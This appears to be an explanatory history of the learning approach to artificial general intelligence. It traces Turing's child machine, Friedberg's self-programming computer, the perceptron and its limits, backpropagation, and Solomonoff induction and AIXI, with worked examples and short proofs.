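# Build a general learner, give it data and let it run: the learning approach to artificial general intelligence and its critics

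## What the learning approach proposes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do, or learn to do, the range of intellectual tasks that people can. One old proposal for building it is to write knowledge and skills into a program by hand. The other, the learning approach, is to build a machine that learns, give it data and let it run with little further engineering. Its supporters expect the machine to learn what programmers would otherwise have to write down item by item. Critics answer that such machines improve for a while and then stall, or that the successful ones succeed because people built more into them than they admit.

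The mathematician Alan Turing made the proposal in two papers. He wrote *Intelligent Machinery* in 1948 as a report for the National Physical Laboratory in London. It was not published until 1968, and *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 1996) reports that it attracted little discussion even then. The famous paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Most of that paper answers objections to the idea that machines could think. Its last section discusses how to build a machine that plays the game well, and proposes the child machine.

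### The child machine

The argument starts from labour. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing leaned towards the lower figures, supposed that visual impressions took up most of the space, and guessed that 10⁹ digits would be enough for the imitation game, at any rate against a blind man. (For scale, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at twice that.) He expected engineers to provide the hardware. The difficulty was the program, which he wrote at a rate of about 1,000 digits a day. Sixty people working steadily for fifty years might therefore finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket":

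60 people × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

Turing's estimate that sixty programmers could spend fifty years writing a program to play the imitation game assumes that they take no days off and make no mistakes. Muggleton remarks in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence* that Turing must have known from his work on early computers how much code gets thrown away.

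Still, three thousand person-years is a finite amount of work, so the estimate gives a reason to look for a quicker method but does not show that programming by hand must fail. The same paper contains a stronger reason to prefer learning. Earlier in it, Turing agrees that nobody can write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for traffic lights, which might one day show red and green together. Hiring more programmers would not solve that problem. But he raised it for a different purpose and never turned it into an argument for learning.

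His quicker method was to copy the way an adult mind comes about. He saw three components in that history: the initial state of the mind, say at birth; the education it receives; and other experience that nobody would call education. Why not program the child's mind, he asked, and then educate it? He compared the child's brain to a notebook fresh from the stationer's: "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." A programmer has to write the mechanism, and education fills the sheets. The whole saving depends on how little mechanism there is, and on that point he offered a "presumably" and a "hope" and no evidence about infants. (Even a learner that starts from scratch, with no knowledge, need not be a blank slate, a distinction that matters in the later argument over how children learn.)

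Turing assumed that educating the child machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. He treated the child program and its education as closely connected problems, because an experimenter has to teach a child machine to find out whether it is any good. "We cannot expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt," he wrote. The experimenter teaches one machine, sees how well it learns, then tries another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

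A teacher chooses the lessons, so very little of this involves raw data, meaning data that nobody has labelled, selected or arranged for the task. Turing came closer to raw data in 1948, when he imagined a robot with cameras, microphones and wheels that would roam the countryside and find things out for itself. According to Proudfoot's *Child machines*, Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine, but gave it up as too slow and impracticable.

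### A learner small enough to follow by hand

Turing did try to teach a child machine. He called the design a P-type machine, and its training used two signals, "pleasure" and "pain". Copeland and Proudfoot give a simplified version with five states, in which A and B stand for any two actions:

| State | Action | Control symbol at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | uncertain |
| 2 | B | 0, definite |
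| 3 | B | 1, tentative |
| 4 | A | uncertain |
| 5 | B | 1, definite |

In each state the machine performs the action and then moves to the next state. The next state's number is found by doubling the present one, adding the control symbol (0 or 1), and taking the remainder after dividing by five. For example, a 0 in state 2 leads to state 4, and a 1 in state 3 leads to state 2. If the symbol is uncertain, the machine picks 0 or 1 at random and enters it in the table as tentative. Pain erases all tentative entries, while pleasure makes them permanent.

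Suppose a trainer wants the machine to alternate strictly between B and A. The machine starts in state 2, does B, moves to state 4 and does A. State 4 has no symbol yet, the draw gives 0, and the machine moves to state 3 and does B. The tentative 1 in state 3 then sends it back to state 2, where it does B again, and the trainer applies pain. Pain erases both the 1 in state 3, which caused the mistake, and the 0 in state 4, which was right.

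This machine illustrates the main terms of the dispute. The learner is the part that people write, and it consists of a learning rule and the structure that the rule adjusts. Here the rule governs how symbols are added and removed, and the structure is the column of symbols. Built-in structure is everything that people fix before learning starts, which here means the five states, the action attached to each, the doubling rule and the two definite entries. The objective is the quantity that learning is meant to raise or lower, here pleasure over pain. Nothing in the machine describes alternation, so the objective matches what the trainer wants only to the extent that the trainer gives pleasure and pain at the right times.

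Credit assignment means working out which parts of a system deserve the credit or blame for a result. The P-type machine hardly does this, so the number of random draws it needs rises steeply with the number of entries it must get right. To learn alternation, it must get two entries right, a 0 in state 4 and a 0 in state 3 (either symbol will do in state 1). If each mistake erases both entries, and the trainer withholds pleasure until both are right, the machine needs six random draws on average, starting with both blank. If pain erased only the faulty entry, it would need four. For a chain of twenty such entries, it would need about two million draws if each mistake erased them all, compared with forty if pain erased only the faulty one.

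A trainer can shorten this by giving pleasure early, but doing so without looking at the table is risky. Pleasure after the first three correct actions would have made both the good 0 in state 4 and the bad 1 in state 3 permanent. The machine would then have reached a plateau, the point at which a running learner stops improving. It would repeat B, A, B, B, A, B forever, and pain could not change this because pain erases only tentative entries.

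Representation is the form in which a system holds what it knows, and it determines what the system can easily learn next. This machine has five states and no outside input, so however it is trained, it cannot produce a pattern that takes six steps to repeat, such as five Bs followed by an A. The table also cannot represent the general idea of alternating, which might help with the next task.

Credit assignment gets harder in a machine that builds new concepts out of old ones, as a growing child machine would have to do. *The Child Machine vs the World Brain* (Sammut, 2013) describes a network in which concepts depend on other concepts, several layers deep. An error shows up when the system uses the topmost concept, but the fault lies in a definition several layers down. If the system finds and repairs that definition, everything it learnt on top of the faulty version is still suspect. Retesting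 all of it could take a lot of work, while waiting for further errors means continuing to use knowledge that may be wrong.

### How Turing's trial went

Turing's own P-type machine was larger than this one, and he added a tape as external memory. He had no computer to run it on, so he used what he called a paper machine, a person with pencil and paper who follows the rules strictly. Copeland and Proudfoot report that he organised the P-type machine into a universal machine, one that can carry out any computation given the right instructions.

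Turing's experiment fell short because of how he taught the machine. His method included leaving the pain signal on continuously while the machine ran, and Proudfoot quotes him as saying that it "learnt so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching". The rules of the small example suggest that learning was slow because constant pain removes tentative entries as fast as they appear. The machine therefore keeps acting at random wherever its table is incomplete, and retains nothing until the trainer steps in. According to Copeland and Proudfoot, the training also required considerable intelligence from the trainer, which undermines the purpose of having the machine learn. Turing called the result "perhaps a little disappointing" because the procedure was too unlike how one would really teach a child. Two years later he still described the method as "too unorthodox" for the experiment to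 count as a real success.

Copeland and Proudfoot point out that Turing seems never to have considered connections with numerical weights. Later training methods raise or lower these weights by small amounts, so that a network moves smoothly towards the right setting. They contrast this with Turing's B-type machines, networks of on-off units that a trainer organises by flipping switches. The P-type's 0s and 1s also change with no values in between.

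Turing described a further limit in 1950, which small steps would not have removed. If a teacher can communicate only by reward and punishment, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. In his example, a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. Supplying the 10⁹ digits of his own estimate at one signal a second, day and night, would take almost 32 years. He concluded that the machine also needs "unemotional" channels, through which a teacher can give it orders in some language. Rewards and punishments would train the machine to obey these orders, which would then greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments needed.

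### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about child machines often treat three separate claims as one.

The necessity claim is that AGI requires learning, because there is too much knowledge, or it is too hard to state, for people to write it all in. Turing held a practical version of this claim. Proudfoot quotes him as saying that education would "in practice" be essential to producing a reasonably intelligent machine in a reasonably short time.

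The single-method claim is that one way of learning, given enough data, is enough for everything. Turing did not commit himself to that. He thought reward and punishment could be at best a part of teaching, and he left open whether the child machine should be as simple as possible or start with a complete system of logical inference. Muggleton finds three routes in the 1950 paper (programming by hand, learning from blank sheets, and learning helped by logic and background knowledge) and says Turing recommends the last. This goes a little further than the text, because Turing is firm about the need for a language but writes only that "opinions may vary" on built-in logic.

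The light-engineering claim is that once the learner exists, people need to do little more than supply data and wait. One passage of Turing's 1948 report sounds similar. He suggests programming the teaching policies into a computer along with the learner, letting the system run for an appreciable period, and then breaking in like an "inspector of schools" to check its progress. But he did not hold the strong form of the claim, because he expected to redesign the machine repeatedly after seeing how it learnt. He had the weaker hope that each child program would be short enough to write easily.

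The learning approach depends a good deal on whether each thing a machine learns makes the next easier to learn. Turing hoped it would, with "a sort of snowball effect" (quoted by Proudfoot). In 1950 he compared the machine to an atomic pile. A neutron entering the pile causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below a critical size and grows if it is above. He asked whether a machine could likewise be supercritical, so that one idea from outside sets off a whole train of others. He admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument, and Muggleton, writing around 2012, considered the problem entirely open. A machine that stays below the critical size reaches a plateau, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, later criticized what he called baby machines for reaching such a plateau.

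Evidence for one of the claims need not support the others. By 2013 machine learning had become a large and successful field, which supports the necessity claim. But Sammut observed that most of its systems learnt one concept at a time, from huge collections of data processed all at once, and that people still guided the learning and generally supplied the structure in the representation. The field's success therefore gave little support to the light-engineering claim.

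### Four questions to ask of any case

To see which of the claims a particular machine supports, one has to know four things about it.

1. What did people build in? The answer covers architecture, search procedures, the rules of a game and any initial concepts, including those that seemed too obvious to mention. Two of the five entries in the small P-type table were already definite before any training began.
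2. What data did they supply? It matters who chose it, labelled it and put it in order, and how much of the teaching went on there.
3. What happened when it ran? A machine may improve steadily, reach a plateau, or get better at something other than what its makers wanted.
4. What did people have to add, or why did it stop? Sometimes the reason has nothing to do with the learner. Turing's project stopped because he had no computer to run it on. By the time he had one, at Manchester, he had moved on to modelling biological growth.

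## Two early learning machines: Friedberg's self-programming computer and the perceptron

In the summer of 1957 Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, had a computer to experiment on, which Turing had lacked. He used an IBM 704 at the company's research centre in Poughkeepsie, New York, to find out whether a computer could write its own programs by trial and error. At about the same time the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, was designing the perceptron, a network that learns from examples to sort patterns into classes. Friedberg's machine did worse than blind guessing. The perceptron learnt reliably, but only the classifications that its narrow form of representation could express.

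### A computer that wrote its own programs

Friedberg's reason for trying was a version of the necessity claim. In January 1958, The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* reported his argument that a machine could be made to translate a language or practise a profession in two ways. Either people reduce the activity to a science exact enough to spell out every step, or they build a machine that can manage without precise instructions.

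Friedberg used the 704 to simulate a much simpler computer, which he named Herman, together with a Teacher and a Learner. Herman ran programs of 64 instructions. Friedberg wanted the Learner to settle, for each location in the program, on the instruction that had most often been part of a successful run. *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961), a survey of the young field, describes the procedure. A generator fills the 64 locations with random instructions. Herman runs the program, and the result is either right or wrong. A success raises the chance that each instruction will appear again in the same location. After a failure, the Learner changes one instruction and Herman runs again.

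The tasks were tiny, such as computing the AND of two stored bits (1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise) and putting the answer in an assigned place. The machine solved some of them, but according to Minsky it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance, meaning drawing a whole new program at random after each failure. Campaigne (1959), in *Some experiments in machine learning*, reports that Friedberg's machine made several hundred thousand errors before its first success. He added that a task made up of two such tasks would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million hours of computing.

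Friedberg told the Crimson that the machine had solved its problems but that he was not satisfied with how it had solved them. He thought he was about as close to his ultimate goal as the first man to notice paper sticking to a comb was to discovering radio.

### Why the credit signal carried so little information

Each run ended in success or failure, and the Learner gave the same credit to all 64 instructions. This would be tolerable if a good instruction tended to do well whatever surrounded it, but instructions in a program depend on one another. Suppose that an early location can hold either "copy the input to cell 5" or "copy the input to cell 6", and a later one can hold either "copy cell 5 to the output" or "copy cell 6 to the output". The program works only if the two instructions use the same cell:

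| | Later instruction reads cell 5 | Later instruction reads cell 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Early instruction writes cell 5 | works | fails |
| Early instruction writes cell 6 | fails | works |

If the four combinations come up equally often, each instruction succeeds half the time, so the success counts give no reason to prefer any instruction, even though two of the four programs are perfect. Success depends on the pair of instructions, and the Learner had nowhere to record credit for a pair.

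Some successes were also accidents. A program that ignores its input and always answers 0 gets AND right for three of the four possible inputs, so one success is weak evidence that any instruction did something useful. In one set of Campaigne's own experiments, the task was to copy a word from one place to another, and about 38% of trials looked successful by accident.

Friedberg's machine did far worse than chance, which a weak signal would not explain. Minsky attributed this to what he called the mesa phenomenon, an explanation he found partly in Friedberg's second paper. In hard problems, a small change usually makes either no difference to performance or a very large one, so a map of performance would consist mostly of flat tablelands with sheer sides. A search that moves in small steps wanders on a tableland and gains no information. Changing one instruction out of 64 is a small step.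 The new program is almost the same as the one that just failed, so it will probably fail too, whereas a completely new program has a fresh chance.

Campaigne compared three ways of changing a program after a failure, mostly in programs of 16 instructions:

| Change after a failure | Tries before success |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole program at random | about 2,500 |
| Rewrite one instruction, taking them in turn | about 6,000 |
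| Rewrite one instruction, chosen by success counts | over 100,000 |

Campaigne's success counts were a simplified version of Friedberg's. They made the search at least forty times slower than having no memory of the past. Campaigne thought this was because a line of code is not a natural unit to give credit to. A programmer could organise the program into units that could properly receive credit, but Campaigne thought that then "the answer to our problem was being built into our approach".

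In *A Learning Machine*, the second part of the work, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the machine by changing the generator and the crediting rule, and sometimes by starting it off with a few useful instructions. According to Minsky, the machine improved but still did a little worse than chance. Friedberg and his colleagues concluded that grading individual instructions can help, because machines with the grading did better than machines without it. Minsky disagreed because he thought each improvement merely made the search take larger and more random steps, which would bring the machine's performance closer to chance whether or not the grading did anything.

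The two sides were using different comparisons. Grading may well have helped a machine that changes little at a time, even if that machine does worse than one that starts afresh. For the learning approach, the comparison with chance is the one that matters, because a learner that does worse than guessing is useless. The clearest success in the second paper came from dividing a problem into parts and solving them one after another, and Minsky points out that this used no reinforcement.

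He still thought machines could learn from success, and his example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which played about as well as an average person. It scored each position by a weighted sum of properties such as mobility and control of the centre. At every move it compared this score with one obtained by looking several moves ahead, and used the sign of the difference to correct the weights. It could therefore learn something from each move, whereas a rule based only on winning or losing would have had one signal per game. But the program only chose weights for a list of properties it already had, so it did not discover for itself what to look for.

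Minsky thought that no learning scheme would be of very general use unless it could build new results out of old ones, as subroutines do in a program. It would also need a graded sequence of problems, each solvable in reasonable time with methods learnt on the earlier ones. The only alternatives he saw were to give the machine advanced resources at the start or to let it explore on the scale of organic evolution. (He did allow that a machine might pick out its own lessons from a complex environment, if its designers arranged for its abilities to mature slowly.)

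Friedberg's experiments are evidence against a rule that credits single instructions in fixed locations for the success of a whole program. They don't show how well a learner would do if it could credit subroutines, and they leave open Campaigne's question of who would supply them.

### The perceptron's learning rule

Minsky asked whether, in a task involving a million decisions, each decision could simply receive a millionth of the credit for success. He answered that this works in special cases where a machine's connections are sufficiently independent of one another, but that such machines, which include perceptrons, are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

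Rosenblatt's machine had three parts. Light fell on a "retina", which was a 20-by-20 grid of photocells in the first hardware version, the Mark I. Association units, wired to the retina largely at random, each responded to some combination of points. Response units gave the answer by adding up the association units' signals, each multiplied by a numerical weight. Training changed only these weights, so the wiring from the retina to the association units was built in.

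Write the signals from the association units as a list of numbers **x** = (x₁, …, xₙ) and the weights as **w** = (w₁, …, wₙ). The perceptron computes the sum **w·x** = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. It answers +1 if the sum is above zero and −1 otherwise. A person supplies the right answer, y, which is also +1 or −1. If the perceptron is right, nothing changes. If it is wrong, the rule is

**w** ← **w** + y**x**

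The perceptron's learning rule raises the weights on the active inputs when the sum was too low and lowers them when it was too high. Inputs that were off did not contribute to the error, so their weights stay the same.

For example, take the task of computing the OR of two bits, where the right answer is +1 if at least one bit is 1. A third input, always 1, gives the machine an adjustable threshold. All weights start at zero, and the trainer presents the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) in rotation. The perceptron makes four mistakes:

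| Input, with the constant 1 | Sum | Answer given | Right answer | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) | 0 | −1 | +1 | (0, 1, 1) |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | +1 | −1 | (0, 1, 0) |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | −1 | +1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | +1 | −1 | (1, 1, 0) |

After that it gets all four inputs right. A theorem guarantees that this kind of training ends if some list of weights **u**, of length 1, separates the two classes by a positive margin γ, meaning that y(**u·x**) is at least γ for every example. If R is the length of the longest input, a perceptron that starts from zero weights makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, regardless of the order or number of examples.

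The proof is short. Each mistake adds y**x** to the weights, which increases **w·u** by at least γ. It also increases the squared length of **w** by at most R², because the cross term 2y(**w·x**) is zero or negative when the perceptron is wrong. After k mistakes, **w·u** is at least kγ and the length of **w** is at most R√k. Since **u** has length 1, **w·u** cannot exceed the length of **w**, so kγ ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ (R/γ)². In the OR example, R is √3 and the best possible γ is 1/3, so the bound is 27 mistakes, while the perceptron made four.

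This result was much stronger than any available for the P-type machine or Herman. If suitable weights exist, a perceptron trained repeatedly on its examples will eventually reach those weights.

### What one layer cannot compute

Suitable weights often do not exist. The simplest example is exclusive-or, which is true if exactly one of two bits is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b, a single layer that computes it would have to satisfy four conditions:

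- for (0,0): b ≤ 0
- for (1,0): w₁ + b > 0
- for (0,1): w₂ + b > 0
- for (1,1): w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the other two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no weights satisfy all four conditions, and training would never stop changing the weights. Friedberg's Learner faced the same pattern in the example of the copying instructions, where the value of each instruction depended on the other and a score for one alone could not express that.

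Adding an input that is on only when both bits are on solves the problem, with weights of 1, 1 and −2. An association unit connected to both points could provide this input. The power of a whole perceptron therefore depends on what its association units can detect, and the learning rule does not improve them. Uhr and Vossler, in *A Pattern Recognition Program that Generates, Evaluates, and Adjusts its Own Operators*, judged that machines with random wiring were relatively poor at identifying patterns. They made an exception for a perceptron that Roberts had modified, but thought his changes had made it essentially nonrandom.

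In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert worked out how many points of the retina each association unit would need as input. They defined the order of a task as the smallest number k such that a perceptron can do it with units that each take input from at most k points. Exclusive-or has order 2.

Parity is the task of telling whether the number of points that are on is odd. For a retina of n points its order is n, so at least one unit must be connected to every point. Rearranging the points doesn't change their parity, so averaging the weights over all rearrangements gives a perceptron that still works, and its sum depends only on how many points are on. If no unit is connected to more than k points, that sum is a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of points that are on. But the sum has to change sign each time that number goes up by one, from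 0 to n, and a polynomial that changes sign n times has degree at least n, so k must be n. On the Mark I's retina, at least one unit would have to be connected to all 400 points.

Connectedness is the task of telling whether a figure is in one piece. Minsky and Papert proved that its order grows without limit as the retina gets larger. They also proved that a perceptron cannot do it if each unit sees only a small region. A figure made of three long parallel lines shows why. At each end, a join connects the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. The figure is in one piece if the two joins go to different lines, and in two pieces if they go to the same line. No small region includes both ends, so the perceptron can only add a score for the left end to a score for the right end, and the task is exclusive-or again. Minsky had expected something like this in 1961, when he wrote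 that combinations of simple properties would almost certainly fail to tell one connected object from two, "even with large nets and long training".

All these theorems concern machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. A network with a layer of hidden units between the input and the output can compute exclusive-or. One hidden unit computes OR, another computes AND, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. Minsky and Papert knew that deeper networks could compute more, but how to train them was an open problem, and they had no theorem about it. They offered an "intuitive judgment" that the extension to many layers was "sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting this judgment was an important research problem.

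### The press, the book and the money

The perceptron had begun with extravagant publicity. In July 1958 *The New York Times* reported on a demonstration by the United States Navy, which was paying for the work. In the demonstration, a simulation on an IBM 704 learnt to tell left from right after about fifty attempts. According to the newspaper, the Navy expected that the machine would one day be able to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt suggested that perceptrons might travel to the planets as mechanical explorers.

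According to the usual story, the 1969 book then ended neural network research and its funding until the 1980s. Papert (1988) wrote that this history gives him a role in a romantic story that resembles a fairy tale. He admitted that there was some hostility behind the book, but said that more fundamental concerns mostly motivated it.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran doubts that the proofs could have had such an effect on their own. His *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) places the controversy in the late 1950s and early 1960s, well before the book came out. In his account, the view that the proofs had ended neural network research became official because a rival approach, symbolic AI, was establishing itself. Symbolic AI programs machines with explicit symbols and rules, and by then it had its own funding and figures of authority. According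 to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, an online history, Olazaran quotes Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research on the gap between his office's support for Rosenblatt and the much larger sums that the defence agency ARPA gave to symbolic AI.

Olazaran's dates make it unlikely that the book started the decline, though it may have discouraged people from returning. He also takes the revival of neural networks in the late 1980s as evidence that the proofs could be interpreted in more than one way. The theorems support him, since the official reading depended on the conjecture about deeper networks, which nobody had proved.

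### Credit for hidden units

When a network's output is wrong, the perceptron rule can correct the weights into the output unit, but it provides no way to determine what the hidden units should have done, because the training data don't give right answers for them. The on-off units made this harder, since a small change to a hidden weight usually leaves every unit's output unchanged and occasionally flips one, which is Minsky's mesa phenomenon again.

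Backpropagation is a method for computing how much each weight in a network contributed to an error. Paul Werbos worked out the main idea in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. It requires units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the error. The chain rule of calculus then gives the effect of each weight on the error.

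Take a network with hidden units h₁, h₂ and so on, weights v₁, v₂ and so on from these to the output o, and a target t. Let the error be E = ½(o − t)², and let every unit use the standard S-shaped curve, whose slope at output o is o(1 − o). The calculation starts at the output and works backwards:

- error signal at the output: δ = (o − t) · o(1 − o)
- error signal at hidden unit j: δⱼ = δ · vⱼ · hⱼ(1 − hⱼ)
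- effect on the error of the weight from input xᵢ to hidden unit j: δⱼ · xᵢ

Suppose the target is 1, the output is 0.5, both hidden units are at 0.5, and their weights to the output are 2 and −1. Then δ is −0.5 × 0.25 = −0.125. The signal at the first hidden unit is −0.125 × 2 × 0.25 = −0.0625, and at the second it is +0.03125. So the first unit should have been more active and the second less active, with a correction twice as large for the first. Training changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, then goes on to the next example.

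Backpropagation also takes relatively little computation. In 1961 Minsky described how a machine could improve by varying its settings slightly and observing the result. If it tests them one at a time, a network with a million weights needs about a million trials for a single step. Backpropagation calculates the effects of small changes to all the weights at once, with only a few times the computation needed to run the network. People still use it to train large networks on text.

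The method has no theorem like the perceptron's. Training can stop at a setting that no small change improves, even when a better one exists elsewhere. The method would not have helped Herman either, because instructions are discrete and give it no slope to follow. It can assign credit only in learners whose designers have made every part smooth.

The proofs of 1969 still hold. No amount of data would have let a perceptron compute parity if each of its association units was connected to only part of the retina. The defect was that people fixed those units before learning began. Backpropagation trains them along with everything else, which removed one reason for pessimism about learning machines. However, it did so using examples labeled with the right answers, which are very different from raw data.

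## Solomonoff's universal predictor: whether one learning method can suffice in principle

The perceptron could learn only what its association units could express, however much data it received. Ray Solomonoff designed a learner without that restriction, because it considers every program that a computer could run. Its only task is to predict the next symbol in a sequence. If some program generates the sequence, the learner's total error stays finite however long the sequence goes on. This theorem is the strongest theoretical support for the claim that one way of learning is enough for everything, but no computer can carry out the method exactly.

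### From useful patterns to all programs

Solomonoff started with a more modest machine, which he described in *An Inductive Inference Machine* (Solomonoff, 1956), a manuscript he passed around at that year's Dartmouth summer workshop on artificial intelligence. A conference paper followed in 1957. The machine would take correctly worked arithmetic problems laid out on a grid and look for small patterns that predicted a missing symbol. It would keep the useful patterns and combine them into new candidates. Solomonoff expected such machines eventually to prove theorems, play good chess and answer questions in English, but he admitted that this one could learn only the most elementary arithmetic. Its discoveries depended on the few ways of combining patterns that he had built in.

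His later proposal replaced those patterns with all possible programs. He dated it to 1960 and published it in 1964. It has three steps:

1. Choose a universal computer, the reference machine, and imagine feeding it random bits as its program. Any particular program of L bits turns up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, and this is its weight.
2. Find every program whose output begins with the data seen so far, x, and add up the weights. Call the total P(x).
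3. Predict that the next bit is 1 with probability P(x1) / (P(x0) + P(x1)), where x1 means the data followed by a 1.

Suppose that the data are 010101 and that only four programs fit them, with lengths invented for the example:

| Program | Length | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 forever | 6 bits | 64/4096 | 0 |
| Print 01 three times, then 1 forever | 10 bits | 4/4096 | 1 |
| Print the seven bits 0101010 | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 0 |
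| Print the seven bits 0101011 | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 1 |

The programs that continue with 0 have 65 of the 70 units of weight, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of about 93%. If the next bit is 1 instead, the predictor discards those two programs, and the program that prints 1 forever has four fifths of the remaining weight. On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs fit any data. The predictor keeps them all, but each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

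Ordinary Bayesian statistics also updates the weights of hypotheses as data arrive, but it leaves people to choose the initial weights. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, credits Solomonoff with partly solving this old problem, because his single distribution can be used in place of any computable choice of initial weights and gives almost the same predictions.

### The error bound

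In 1964 Solomonoff could not prove that his predictor was accurate. He acknowledged in the abstract of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) that the paper contained few rigorous results. In a later lecture, *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, he recalled that a journal asked him in 1968 to review a paper by David Willis, who had made the system exact. Solomonoff took about six months to understand the paper. He then improved Willis's result into a convergence theorem, which he published in 1978.

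Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the true source, which may itself involve chance. At each step let p be the true probability that the next bit is 1, and q the predictor's probability. Apart from a small constant that depends on technical definitions, the theorem is:

expected total of (p − q)² over all steps ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

For a 1,000-bit source the limit is about 347, even if the sequence never ends. (Some authors give twice this figure, because they add up the errors for both symbols.)

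The proof uses the true source's initial weight, which is at least 2⁻ᴷ. The predictor therefore gives any sequence at least 2⁻ᴷ times its true probability, so the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the predictor's is at most K ln 2. The expected value of this logarithm is a sum with one term for each step, and each term is at least 2(p − q)², which gives the bound.

If the source is deterministic, the argument also limits the number of wrong guesses. Each time the predictor guesses the wrong bit, it has given the right one a probability of at most ½, so the probability it assigns to the whole sequence falls by at least half. That probability cannot fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the predictor can make at most 1,000 wrong guesses. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, describe the predictor as perfect after its last mistake, but an observer could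 not tell which mistake was the last.

The theorem guarantees that the total error is finite, but a large error can still come at any time. A very short program can print a million 0s and then switch to 1s, and the predictor will be almost certain of another 0 when the switch comes. Solomonoff overstated the result when he claimed in his lecture that individual errors must approach zero faster than 1/n, where n is the length of the sequence.

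The bound is also weak for complicated sources. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, explains how a limit on total squared error also limits the number of large errors. For the 1,000-bit source, the prediction can be off by more than 0.1 up to about 34,700 times on average. If the shortest program for a child's surroundings has a billion bits, the limit on total squared error is 347 million, which guarantees little about the first years of life.

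Raw data often mix a pattern with material that follows no pattern. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, discuss sequences such as 00 11 00 00 11, in which every second bit repeats the one before. There may be no program that generates the first bit of each pair, so the theorem does not apply to the whole sequence. The predictor's error on the repeated bits still tends to zero. But the bound on the total squared error for patterns of this kind grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes the pattern, whereas the original bound grows only in proportion to program length.

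### Why no computer can run it

Computing P(x) means finding every program whose output begins with x. Some programs run for a very long time without printing anything, and no general method can determine whether such a program will ever print again. If one runs all programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each as its output matches, the total rises towards P(x), but nobody can know how much is still missing. Solomonoff compared this to approximating √2, except that one can always calculate how far off an approximation to √2 might be.

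A better method of calculation would not help, because every predictor that a computer can run has some simple sequences that it never learns. For any such predictor, there is a program that runs it on the bits so far and then prints whichever bit it rates less likely. The predictor gives the true bit a probability of at most ½ at every step, so its squared error is at least ¼ each time and the total grows without limit. The sequence is still simple, because the program that prints it is only slightly longer than the predictor.

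This did not trouble Solomonoff. He said that people who use an approximation want to know how well it predicts, and they can test that on data. He called the ideal a "Gold Standard" for judging other methods. Grau-Moya and colleagues quote Minsky calling the theory "the most important discovery since Gödel", though he also listed Solomonoff's research programme among those that had stalled.

### AIXI: adding action and reward

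A predictor watches a sequence that it cannot affect. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the method to an agent, AIXI, that acts in a world and receives rewards. Each program now stands for a possible world, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. AIXI gives each program that fits its history a weight of 2 to the minus its length. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to some final step m:

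action at step t = arg max over aₜ of Σ over eₜ … max over aₘ of Σ over eₘ of (rₜ + … + rₘ) × Σ over q of 2^(−length of q)

Here a is an action, e is the result (an observation and a reward r), and q ranges over the programs that would return exactly those results for those actions. The maximums and sums alternate because the agent chooses an action, sees what happens and chooses again. Özkural (2018), in *The Foundations of Deep Learning with a Path Towards General Intelligence*, describes AIXI as optimal but incomputable, so any practical agent can only approximate it.

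In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues published MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI. They replaced the set of all programs with context trees, which predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. The agent averages over all trees up to a chosen depth, giving simpler ones more weight. The averaging is fast because at each branch the agent gives half the weight to stopping there and half to looking one bit further back. It chooses actions by sampling possible futures instead of examining all of them.

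The same program learnt tic-tac-toe, a poker game with three cards and several small mazes without being told the rules. It improved at, but did not master, a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the board. One learner could therefore handle several unrelated tasks, but the tasks were tiny and the program's designers had fixed how far back it could look. A context tree that looks back twenty bits cannot represent a rule that depends on a bit a thousand places earlier.

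### Can any learner be general?

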